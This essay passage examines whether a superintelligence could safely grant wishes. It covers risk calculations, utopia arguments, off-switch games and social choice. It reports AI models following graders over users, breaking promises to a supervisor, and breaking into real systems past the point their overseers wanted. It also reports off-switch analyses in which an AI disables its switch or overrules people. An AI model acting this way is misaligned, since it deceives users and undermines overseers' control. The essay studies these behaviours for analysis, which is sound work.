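In a simplified case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If building it succeeds and cures ageing, they have 1,000, and if it fails, they all die at once. With a risk *p* of failure, building it gives them (1 − *p*) × 1,000 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 96%.

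Bostrom uses 1,400 years instead of 1,000 and gets a limit of 97%. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

More generally, the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of the value of life without superintelligence to the value of life with it. It depends heavily on how one values those 1,000 years and which people one counts.

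| Change to the simplified case | Break-even risk of death |
|---|---|
| No change | 96% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 98% |
| Life after success is a tenth as good | 60% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| Mild caution: extra years matter less the more one has | 91% |
| Impatience: each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| A million years of future generations count too | 0.1% |

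Doubling the quality of life hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, which was already close to 100%. But if life after success were not worth living, no risk would be acceptable, so the limit depends on the worth premise. The row on caution uses a figure that Bostrom takes from health economics. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though their expected number of years would be the same if they refused. More cautious people would set a much lower limit. Someone who thinks 1,000 years would be only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of at most 50%.

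Counting future generations changes the limit most. The last row assumes that today's population would otherwise continue for a million years, so extinction would destroy far more life than longer lifespans could add. The limit rises again if superintelligence would protect future generations from other dangers. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction without superintelligence and no other extinction risk with it, a risk of about 10% from superintelligence itself would break even. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept larger ones. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, but notes that even very long delays can be best when they are counted.

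Most people who worry about AI want to delay it rather than give it up forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if research makes AI steadily safer while people continue to die at 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained in another year outweighs the deaths in that year. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks.

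Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it shrinks by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and people should then launch despite a remaining risk of nearly 19%. If it halves every year, they should wait about four years, until it is close to 3%. If it shrinks by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and they should launch at once. A more detailed version that includes the safety windfall often favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait.

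The strongest reply concerns who gets the extra years of life. Bostrom notes that the risk figure can also be read as the share of people who die. On that reading, the simplified case breaks even when a launch kills 96% of humanity and lets the other 4% live for 1,000 years. Few people would call that fair, and the 96% would have had no say. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would quote its surgery comparison and forget the moral and practical problems that the calculations leave out. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse this way of judging, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

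The argument implies that people now alive might reasonably try for a good outcome at lower odds than they would otherwise accept, but only if success would give them centuries worth having. The argument doesn't make a good outcome any more likely.

### How the premises combine

A superintelligence would need less good will to grant people's wishes if doing so took few of its resources, and self-correction could help a well-meaning one understand people better. Neither makes it much more likely that it would show restraint or that the result would be worth having. The conclusion depends on every premise, so one weak premise can undermine it even if the others are strong. If six independent premises are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 53% (0.9⁶). To be 90% sure of the conclusion, one would have to be more than 98% sure of each premise.

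The chance that all six premises hold is higher if some of them make others more likely. Suppose good will raises the chance of understanding to 98% and of restraint to 97%, while the other four premises stay at 90%. The chance that all six hold is then about 62%. If the premises always held or failed together, it would be 90%.

Other premises make each other less likely. The more an AI can do, the less anybody needs a nurse, so great ability may make worth less likely. It may also threaten restraint, because a more capable machine is more valuable to anyone who wants to seize it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that even a perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. In his view, the basic danger is how much power the AI confers, whoever controls it. If no two premises ever failed together,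 the six 10% risks would add up to 60%, leaving only a 40% chance that all six premises hold.

Calculations like these are easy to misuse, because almost any prediction looks improbable once it is split into enough steps. MIRI's case for extinction also depends on several premises: that AI will far surpass us, that it will pursue goals persistently, that the goals will be wrong, and that nobody will stop it in time. The 90% figure is only an example. Whatever the true figures are, a good argument for one premise is worth more if it also supports others.

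### A pleasant future that wastes most of its value

Suppose all six premises held. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that the result could still fall far short of what was possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion very happy people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. That is close to what optimists about benevolent superintelligence hope for.

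The essay scores futures on a scale from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best future that humanity could realistically reach. A future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the two. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' summary, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the utopia, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken about which option is more valuable. They don't claim that anyone should take the gamble.

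One of their reasons is that people can live through a moral disaster without noticing. Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. A future society might own conscious computer programs as we own software, or ban the best experiences because they seem unnatural. It might also stay small when it could have filled the galaxy with happy people. These choices could be terrible mistakes even if every citizen were content.

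The paper's simple model multiplies several such factors together to get the value of the future. Each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, so the average score is 0.5 however many factors there are. But the average value of the future halves with each added factor, and with five it is only about 0.03. In one example with six factors, five score between 0.87 and 0.99 and the other scores 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021. The paper compares this to a person whose life is going wonderfully apart from severe depression.

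This result comes from multiplying the factors, and one could reasonably add them instead. One complete failure out of six would then remove a sixth of the value rather than nearly all of it. Some goods plainly multiply, since a long life is worth nothing if every moment of it is worthless. It's less obvious that a happy and free society loses almost all its value if its people are too much alike.

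In a more systematic argument, Forethought divides moral views into "easygoing" ones, which count many futures as nearly ideal, and "fussy" ones, which count very few. About 20 billion galaxies could be settled, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect society that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

Putting a ceiling on how much good a future can contain doesn't always make a near-ideal future easy to reach. Many views with such a ceiling add up the good and the bad separately. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then be close to the ceiling for good things, but if even one part in 10²² went badly, the bad would amount to a whole star system's worth, which could cancel more than half of the value. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling do make a near-ideal future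 easy to reach, but they have an odd consequence. When vast amounts of good and bad almost balance, adding one happy solar system can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

Some readers accept the reasoning but question its use. *Better Futures* compares the ideal future to a small island that humanity is trying to reach. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* objected to this picture. Since we will probably miss the island, the commenter would rather improve the ship. Moorhouse hoped that both aims would lead to similar actions, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. He also warned against treating a low score as a bleak future, because a world that scored almost zero on this scale could still contain far more joy and freedom than ours.

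That concession matters more than the score to someone who wants her wishes granted. She wouldn't feel any loss if distant galaxies stayed empty, but she might have reason to care if the AI that served her was conscious and miserable. The common-sense utopia rules out that suffering only because it is described as having none.

In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving the century without a near-total loss of value, but he expects a surviving future to achieve less than 10% of the value it could. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), while perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9). He is much less sure that anyone knows how to perfect those futures.

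### What forecasters expect

Experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10% and 90%.

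Surveys give lower figures. MacAskill cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the median researcher gave the worst outcome 5%. MacAskill also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%.

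These surveys came before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and their results depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control the AI. The median was 10%, though it should have been no higher than 5%, because losing control is only one way the outcome could happen. The questions also class disempowerment as a disaster comparable to extinction, so a researcher who expected Nesov's future, in which people live in comfort and control almost nothing, could have counted it as extremely good on one question and as a catastrophe on another.

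## What would it take to grant a wish safely?

A wish usually names a result but not how to get it. Between people this rarely matters. If you ask a fireman to get your mother out of a burning building, he won't consider blowing it up. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair makes the same request of a device that excludes no methods, and his mother is thrown out of the building by an explosion that kills her.

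The device, an Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its user sets it to reset 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the probability of tails rises from 50% to 99%. The pump has no mind and can't understand English, so the man gives it a photograph of his mother and sets it to make futures more likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre.

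If he had forbidden explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He could forbid that too, but the list of things he wants has no obvious end. He wants her alive, unburned, not terrified, and still in touch with the people she knows. He would reluctantly sacrifice the family dog to save her, but not a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A powerful genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the standards of the person asking. That person could then say "do what I should wish for", or not make a wish at all.

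The explosion happens because the man asked for as much distance as possible, and an explosion moves a person farther than a staircase does. If the pump had only made "outside within twenty minutes" somewhat likelier, the result would usually have been an ordinary rescue, because people leave burning buildings on foot or over a fireman's shoulder far more often than they are blown out of them. A wish-granter that makes only modest changes can rely on what normally happens. A superintelligence asked to end ageing can't, because there is no normal way to do it.

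Granting someone's wish safely also doesn't seem to require sharing all of their standards. A plumber can fix your sink without sharing your religion, as long as he knows roughly what you would mind and cares enough not to do it. An AI serving millions of people couldn't share all their standards, because those standards conflict. But it would need to know much better than the plumber what people would mind, and care much more about avoiding it, because it could do far more harm.

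### One wish, three readings

A wish can go wrong even if no genie twists it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Suppose she asks an AI to arrange the marriage.

Her wish, taken literally, is for a legal status. The AI could grant it by forging a certificate, or by ruining the man's other prospects until he gave in. Either would horrify her, because her wording leaves out almost everything she wants from a marriage.

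She means for him to love her, choose her freely and be happy with her. An AI that understood this might help her find him again and write a good letter. He writes back, they marry, and three years later they can't stand each other. The AI did what she meant, but she was wrong about him. Her intention may also have had gaps. Perhaps she never asked herself whether she would want him if he didn't want children.

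Her informed wish, the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought it through, is not to marry him. If the AI acts on that wish without telling her, it grants a request she never made. For example, she asks for a wedding, and the AI arranges for him to get an excellent job offer in another country. She can't check whether the AI was right, because the marriage never takes place.

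An obvious remedy is for the AI to tell her what it expects and let her choose. She may change her mind, and the AI no longer has to act on a guess about what she would want. This leaves open how hard the AI may try to persuade her. Some relevant facts are also hard to convey. Even if the AI describes twenty years of marriage to this man, she won't know what they would be like.

### Could a better-informed self decide?

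Philosophers have tried to close that gap by imagining an adviser who is the same person with all the information. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) quotes and examines Peter Railton's definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid knowledge and made no mistakes in reasoning. The phrase "want himself to want" matters because the informed man's own desires may not suit his ordinary self. A man who had tasted every wine might want an expensive one for himself, but he wouldn't want his ordinary self, who couldn't tell it from a cheap one, to pay for it.

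David Enoch, another philosopher, asked why the wishes of this improved self should count. We clean a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning it would be pointless. Likewise, he argued, improving people's wishes makes sense only if there is already a right answer about what is good for them, independent of their wishes. Sobel replied that the purpose of information is to make a wish concern the real option rather than a mistaken picture of it. Someone can clean her palate between ice creams to find out which flavour she likes best without believing that one is objectively correct. An AI could use informed wishes without settling this argument, since it needs only good evidence of what would suit someone.

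Sobel defends the idea, though he had earlier attacked its fullest version in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and living one may make a person unable to appreciate the other. Sobel considered an adviser who lives every life in turn, forgets each before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Such an adviser might be unable to weigh the lives fairly, or might go mad. It might also see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead, in which case an AI that granted the adviser's informed wish would kill a healthy person.

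Connie Rosati made a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Unlike choosing peach ice cream over licorice, choosing a life of close attention to other people over one of cheerful obtuseness changes your tastes, because each life produces a different sort of judge. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it had no character of its own with which to prefer either.

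Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to their advisers. A blunt woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how the woman hurts her friends. If the woman has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes would move someone who hates chocolate.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to a more limited adviser, who knows as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. An informed wish, in the sense used here, requires knowledge closer to that of the limited adviser. The woman who wants to marry needs to hear about the man's temper and his debts, not to live every life open to her. The objections therefore matter little for ordinary wishes, but they matter much more for wishes that would change the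 person who makes them, and a superintelligence could grant many of those.

For those cases Shemmer proposes a useful minimum. An adviser may have changed in ways that the facts allow but don't require, as when he has converted to a religion and now wants his old self to convert too. Shemmer would permit only advice that the adviser could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust. Without such a justification, he writes, advice "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition." A superintelligence might often have good reasons that no human could follow. The only available judge of its advice might then be another AI, which people would have to trust first.

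### A screen for wishes

An AI can refuse a request for a plague without a complete theory of what is good for anyone. It could apply a series of rougher tests to each request, based on the definition of a safe wish. Suppose a man whose daughter has died asks the AI to remove his capacity for grief.

The AI would first consider harm to others. The man's son would lose the one person who could mourn with him. That is a real loss, but the law lets people cause similar losses by emigrating. The public should set the limit on harm through its laws, because the man would set it too high and his son might set it too low. The limit has to cover risks as well as certain harms, since a private experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would kill one person on average. But it can't forbid all risk, or no one could drive. The AI's job would be to estimate how likely and how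 serious the harm is.

It would then ask whether it could undo the change. If it could restore the man's grief exactly, it could remove it for a month and ask him again. A more capable AI could reverse more of its changes, which would make some wishes safer to grant. But if he had sat through his daughter's funeral feeling nothing, even a perfect reversal wouldn't give him back that day. The AI could judge whether a change is reversible, since that is mostly a factual question, but the man should decide how much risk of being stuck with it is acceptable, perhaps with a legally required waiting period for drastic changes.

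Regret is harder to test, because the change may remove the feeling that would count against it. For example, a man who can no longer grieve may not miss being able to. The AI can't rely on predicting whether he will complain afterwards, since a drug that made people content with anything would pass that test. It would have to consider what he thinks now, what he would think after the change, and what he would think if he had his grief back after a trial. These opinions may differ, and he should decide how much each one counts, preferably when the loss is less recent.

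The man's wish gives him no power over anyone, but some wishes would. A general might ask for a shield that no missile can get through. His country could then attack others without fear of retaliation, even though the shield itself hurts nobody, the AI could take it down again, and the general would never regret it. The AI would also have to judge requests together, because somebody could acquire an army through purchases that are each harmless. Neither the asker nor the company that runs the AI should set the limit on power, since either could benefit from a loose one. A government has the same conflict of interest when the request is its own. The limit would therefore have to come from some arrangement in which the people who would lose power can say no.

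The AI should let the asker decide when a wish mainly concerns his own life and the tests leave doubt about whether to grant it. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the man will regret losing his grief, it should tell him so rather than overrule him. It could describe what it expects, offer a trial and ask what he wants. He should also decide how often it asks, because frequent questions would be tiresome.

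A screen like this would stop most of the obvious disasters, but every test in it depends on the AI's forecasts, so it protects people only if the AI is honest with them. A dishonest AI could forecast regret because it wanted to refuse the man, or contentment because it wanted to please him.

### When would a benevolent AI ask?

Some researchers have tried to design AIs whose purpose includes asking people what they want. In an assistance game, a human and an AI share a payoff that depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The AI therefore gains by watching her and learning from her corrections. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the idea to the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Without being told which house a player had in mind, the assistant worked out the shape of a roof from the player's actions and finished it while the player built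 another part. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of deference to one decision. An AI is considering an action that may be good or bad for a woman. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

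Say the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 6 (0.6 × 10).

If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, she allows a good action only 80% of the time, which adds 4.8 (0.6 × 0.8 × 10), and allows a bad one 20% of the time, which subtracts 1.6 (0.4 × 0.2 × 20). Asking is then worth 3.2 and is still the best option. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) sets up the game similarly, with one probability that the action is good and another that the human chooses rationally.

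| How sure the AI is that the action is good | How often she errs | Value of acting | Value of switching off | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the AI is certain that the action is worth +10. If it asks, there is a one in five chance that she will wrongly stop the action, so asking is worth only 8. Because the AI wants what is best for her, it does better not to ask. This can be true even when the AI isn't completely certain. With these payoffs and a 20% error rate, asking is best only while the AI's confidence that the action is good for her is between about 33% and 89%. If she erred just 1% of the time, the AI should keep asking until it was 99.5% sure.

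Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that asking is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. An AI that is certain of the outcome has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. Their example of a human who errs is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

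To a superintelligence, most adults might look like that toddler. The AI in this game defers because it doesn't know enough, so the better it understood a woman, the more often it would have reason to overrule her. People would have a good deal of non-interference at first but lose it as the AI learned. They would never have non-domination, since the AI decides when to ask. So if the AI cares only about how things turn out for people, understanding them better gives it less reason to restrain itself.

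One could reply that a benevolent AI would count the value people place on choosing for themselves, but a fixed bonus for being asked would protect only small choices. The AI would let the woman choose her own curtains but would still overrule her on larger matters, such as surgery. If being asked is worth an extra 3 to her, asking is worth 11 in the last row, which is more than acting, and any bonus above 2 would be enough. But if the action were worth 1,000, her 20% error rate would lose her 200 on average, and a bonus of 3 would make no difference.

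A firm rule that the AI never overrules an informed adult about her own life would protect the large choices too, but that rule wouldn't follow from wanting the best results for her. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. An AI can accept every correction and still do people no good, and a very beneficial AI can refuse all correction, so anyone who wants both properties has to ask for both.

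Obedience also has a drawback. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can always do better for them than one that follows their literal orders. The advantage shrinks if the robot misunderstands what people care about. The paper therefore suggests that robots should sometimes disobey orders but err on the side of obedience.

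Making the AI permanently unsure of itself is a poor way to keep it asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the AI less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A superintelligence would have very many. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that the AI will defer to people. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, or might not trust that a person's decision reveals what she really wants.

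Whether an AI defers to a person also depends on what each of them knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the two have different information, the AI may have reason to avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person. Telling the person more can even make the AI defer less. In the original game, the AI can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. A real superintelligence could learn a lot about her from her messages and medical records.

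### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Because chatbots already interpret everyday requests well, some people conclude that the problem of wishes is mostly solved. Some also argue that understanding makes good will easier to produce. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs made by anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange, alien drives. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but left them with other motives. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argues that training differs from evolution in an important way. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive, but a model that has read a vast amount of human writing already has concepts of goodness and of a helpful person, so training can build on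 them.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, adds that it hasn't been very hard to make AIs into reasonable assistants. He thinks people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely should become less worried when later chatbots don't.

This is a good reply to the claim that AIs must turn out alien. But someone can understand people's wishes without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does. A model also has concepts other than goodness, such as what its grader (whatever scores its answers in training) rewards. Since training rewards high scores, it could build the model's motives on that concept instead of on goodness. The two motives would look the same as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour.

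Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell whether a model is following the wishes of its graders or those of its users or developer. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain way of writing code and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed whose wishes the model was following.

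Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their response to the other authorities changed much less. In a separate test, someone asked a late version for a random odd number. It noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These were unfinished models, so the results don't show much about how often released products behave this way. But they are good evidence that training by reward can teach a model to seek approval, which is how the good will premise was most likely to fail.

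Other evidence comes from models that followed instructions too far. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, pursuing their task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

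In the most serious case, the model repeatedly concluded that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic then showed the same signs one at a time to separate copies that hadn't been working on the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently understand its situation, but its commitment to the task seems to have interfered.

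The models over-complied by continuing past the point where anyone who had set the task would have wanted them to stop. None of them pursued its own goals or tried to hide what it had done. They failed in the same way as Yudkowsky's pump, even though they understand English well.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. One model became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulation of the most serious case, the model that had been responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The original tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it had tested these models before release and hadn't foreseen anything so serious.

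### Aiming at more than avoiding harm

Even an AI that never did harm might not do people much good. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare today's alignment research to psychology in the twentieth century, when researchers learned a lot about mental illness but much less about living well. Current models refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, but a model can refuse all of them and still flatter its users or waste their time. Fixing such faults one by one often means waiting until they have hurt somebody.

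The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI that remains safe and actively supports human flourishing. By flourishing they mean things like health, close relationships, character and a sense of purpose. They expect people and cultures to disagree about the details, so they want many centres of oversight rather than a single authority. Users would choose their AI's goals. Some might want an AI that just follows instructions, while others might authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals.

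The distinction gives a sensible answer to who should set the limits in private matters. The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart could have chosen an AI that warned her, or one that kept its opinions to itself. The distinction also makes an informed wish less mysterious, because the AI would work from aims she had stated. However, Laukkonen and colleagues present a research programme rather than a finished method. An AI that sought approval could still claim to support someone's flourishing while telling her whatever she liked to hear.

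Consent also has to cover situations that the person didn't foresee when giving it. Suppose a man authorises his AI to keep him from drinking, then asks it for a glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding. He may have been sober and well informed both times. Sobel noticed the same difficulty with ideal advisers, since the best-informed version of a person at twenty may disagree with the best-informed version at sixty. The man could have told the AI in advance what to do about weddings, but he couldn't have listed every occasion when he might reasonably change his mind.

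## What happens when people's wishes conflict?

Even an AI that understood everybody perfectly couldn't grant every wish, because some people's wishes rule out other people's. Wishes can conflict over scarce things, rank, how other people live, and beings that can't consent. The compatibility premise allows some conflict, since it says only that the AI could grant most people's wishes without thwarting anyone else's. Much of the hope that this is true depends on abundance.

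### What abundance can settle

A superintelligence could settle most conflicts over scarce things, such as drugs, food and houses, by making more of them. But there are some things nobody can make more of. If two religions want the same hill in Jerusalem, an exact copy on another planet would probably satisfy neither.

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argued that no amount of growth could satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. He called the things people compete for here positional goods. Many economists now use the term more narrowly, for things people value by comparing themselves with others. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality.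 The supply of Old Master paintings is fixed because the painters are dead, while an undiscovered beach loses its quality once everyone has discovered it. High rank is the purest case, since only one person in a hundred can be first and the average rank stays at 50.5 however rich they all become.

Hirsch described what happens when too many people want such a good. They may crowd in and spoil it, as when each new suburb cuts the last one off from the countryside. They may bid against each other, so that the richest get the land. Or they may have to work harder for the same prize. If a hundred people compete for one senior job and each studies for two extra years, they spend 200 extra years studying between them, and there is still only one job. AI tutors wouldn't help, because every candidate would have one.

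Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, is more hopeful and thinks this competition spreads the benefits of growth. That is plausible while people get ahead by making things that others want to buy, but it would not be if machines made everything. A better remedy is to have more contests. A society with ten thousand sports and crafts has ten thousand champions, and many people care more about their standing among friends than among strangers. But more contests would not help someone who wants to be president, because only one person can hold that position at a time.

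Conflicts over how other people live are harder to settle with wealth. A man who wants his neighbours to pray won't get his wish just because an AI makes them all rich. Wealth might even increase disagreement. People today mostly agree that health, money and freedom are good, partly because these help with almost any goal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that this agreement will break down when people have plenty of all three and turn to their ultimate goals. Small differences in what people value could then lead them to want very different lives. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires both want to cure diseases, but with enough technology, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second might consider a disaster.

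The beings that can't consent include children, animals and perhaps digital minds (conscious computer programs). Abundance could help the animals. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and most people would have little reason to if machines made equally good meat for less. But the same technology might let someone create digital minds that enjoyed being servants and never complained. An AI that counted only stated wishes would find no conflict between such a mind and its owner, even if the arrangement was wrong. It would also find none between a baby and parents who wanted to make the baby permanently obedient.

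### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that when people have preferences about how others live, no rule for settling their conflicts can always satisfy two principles that each seem harmless. The first is that society should leave choices that seem purely personal to you, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours mind. The second, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

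Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
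|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each of them has one right. Prude may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he chooses nobody. Lewd may decide whether he reads it or nobody does, and he chooses to read it. Both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer that too.

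Society therefore prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, Prude reading to Lewd reading, and Lewd reading to nobody reading. Whichever outcome it picks, it prefers another.

The same problem arises outside this book. Suppose one person has the right to decide between outcomes *w* and *x*, and another between *y* and *z*. The first ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, from best to worst, and the second ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Their choices put *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*. Both people prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so the Pareto principle puts *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Every outcome then ranks below another. If the two rights cover the same pair of outcomes, they conflict whenever the two people disagree. So no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also give two people even one private choice each.

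A benevolent AI therefore can't promise both to leave private choices alone and to bring about whatever everyone prefers. It would do better to break the second promise. Lewd and Prude agree that Prude should read the book, but only because each cares what the other reads. That kind of agreement deserves less weight than a person's own choice of book. The economist Julian Blau showed that the paradox depends on such meddlesome preferences. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's choices. A superintelligence might be able to teach people that respect, but reshaping their values until they stopped conflicting would be far more intrusive than choosing their books.

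### Can people waive their rights?

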